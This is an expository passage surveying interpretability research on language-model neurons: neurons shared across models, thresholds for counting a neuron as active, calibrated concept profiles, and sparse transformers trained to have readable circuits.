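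The limits of single neurons were clearest with phrases. The researchers picked the best single neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated these neurons almost never contained the phrase, even though the neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection. The text that most activated dictionary features contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

The same study found that many dictionary features each match a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, these features account for about half of the feature activations in late layers. In a dictionary with a million entries, only 22,000 recurred under a different random seed. This is close to the number of neurons in that layer, counting positive and negative sides separately (20,480). Dictionaries are therefore unstable mostly in the entries that do not correspond to a neuron.

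*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends the search for small groups of neurons beyond tasks chosen in advance to behaviours that recur across text.

### Neurons that different models share

We could learn little about other models from a circuit if its neurons' roles were accidents of one training run. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that appear in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same 10 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each is the other's closest match.

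They compared similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, at sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons therefore gives about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many matches, so a smaller share of the neurons match in larger models. Image models followed the same pattern.

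A more controlled comparison used pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

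The results from untrained models show that the matches don't come simply from having more neurons to choose from. When the researchers compared trained models on mismatched positions in the text, they found only about 20 to 100 matches, with no trend.

The researchers also estimated each neuron's selectivity from how strongly its output weights single out a few tokens. The average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. This measure is indirect, since a neuron can have one clear role without promoting particular tokens.

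A more direct test used one shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The neuron achieved an F1 score of 0.98, while an unshared neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than picking at random (0.06). The researchers chose the shared neuron because it was selective, so its score may not be typical of shared neurons.

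Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a problem of allocating limited space. In their mathematical model, features differ in importance, and the r-th most important has an importance proportional to 1/r^β, with β greater than 1. Let s be how far a feature outweighs the others in its best neuron. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s), and the total of all the s values can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons. The best allocation is

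s = (R/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank R, and zero for all the others.

With β = 2 and a budget of 10,000, R is 101. If a feature needs an s of at least 3 to be recognisable in another model, the top 50 qualify. With four times as many neurons, R is 201 and the top 100 qualify. The number of shared neurons therefore doubles when the total quadruples, which is an exponent of 0.5. The neurons that were already shared also become cleaner, with the s of the tenth feature rising from 101 to 403. The exponent is 1/β, so to match the measured values, β must be between about 1.4 and 2. The researchers assumed this distribution of importance and did not measure it in the models, so the calculation is only a possible explanation.

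Matching neurons one to one also misses some shared concepts. If one model represents "red" with one neuron and another with three, the method may not match them. An unmatched neuron may still have a single clear role in its own model, so the falling share of matched neurons does not contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one.

### When a neuron counts as active

Reading a set code requires knowing which neurons are active. This is simple with ReLU, because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, but SiLU outputs are almost never exactly zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of activations were zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU.

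Many of the nonzero values are tiny. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), modern models are effectively sparse even though they have no strict zeros. Estimates of how sparse they are depend on the purpose. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of SiLU outputs in LLaMA-2 are close to zero. For engineers who want to save computing time, *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that 40–50% of activations can be skipped with little loss of accuracy.

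A poorly chosen threshold can create or erase a result. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) counts a unit as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. Wilam searched two code models for units that respond to a programming construct, such as a loop, rather than just to its keyword. With a threshold of 0.001, nearly every unit counted as active. With 0.1, almost none were specific to a construct. Differences between constructs appeared only at 0.5, which Wilam then used throughout.

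A single limit also ignores differences in how much neurons normally vary. Suppose neuron A normally varies by about 0.1 and neuron B by about 10. On prompts with a for loop, A averages 0.4 and B averages 8. On prompts where the word "for" appears in another role, A averages 0.1 and B averages 5. A limit of 0.5 would mark B as active in both cases and A in neither. But A's two averages differ by three times its normal variation, while B's differ by less than a third of its normal variation.

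Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, therefore measures each neuron in units of its own variation:

profile = (average with the construct − average with the keyword alone) / normal spread

The profile is 3 for A and 0.3 for B. To measure how much profiles normally vary, a program generates prompts that resemble ordinary code, drawing variable names, length, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in a large collection of Python files. It does this twice, and the difference between the two resulting profiles is the noise level for judging any other difference. Nine checks are run before a profile is interpreted, and failing either of two of them rules out interpretation. One of these two compares the real profile with profiles calculated after shuffling the labels "construct" and "keyword alone". The real profile must be stronger than 95% of the shuffled ones to pass.

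The method makes readings repeatable, but it does not produce a natural boundary between active and inactive neurons. Wilam lists the neurons that carry a construct by taking the top 5% of the profile, which is another convention. The list also depends on the prompts. In OpenCoder-1.5B, changing the proportions of names, lengths and other features in the prompts typically moved the profile by more than twice the noise level. A high value shows that a neuron responds to a construct, but it does not show whether the model uses that neuron.

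### Training models to be easier to read

Researchers can also train a model so that its code is less distributed from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and limited their connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. The researchers also mildly limited activity, to about one activation in four.

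They used 20 simple tasks to compare a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code equally well. For each task, they removed as much of each network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model.

One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

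Another circuit detects whether a list sits inside another list, and it stores the answer in the strength of an activation. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in ten tokens would give 0.2 and one would give 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 could separate nested lists from simple ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as simple, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

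This is about as complete an explanation as anyone has given of a language model's behaviour, but it relies on sparse models, which Gao and colleagues estimate need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several polysemantic neurons. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

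Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. After the ReLU, it keeps only the eight largest activations at each token. They scored 100 random neurons by having a language model describe each one from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to predict where else the neuron would be active.

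| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equal prediction loss | 1,024 | none | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, equal width | 8,192 | none | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Extra width accounts for little of the improvement, so most of it comes from the limit on activity. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer was enough to keep at least 95% of the probability of the model's next word, and the median was 12 neurons. These counts are for single prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the 200 neurons in Llama.

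The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model to predict equally well. The researchers estimate that lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide. Very wide and sparse layers also leave some neurons unused. With 16,384 neurons and the same limit of eight, 22.9% were practically never active.

This model's units are known, so it can be used to test dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained two kinds, a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, on one layer. Neither recovered the neurons exactly, even though each was given the correct number of entries and the correct limit on activity. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and its closest dictionary entry was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder.

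The researchers also trained an ordinary, narrower layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the narrower layer mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.
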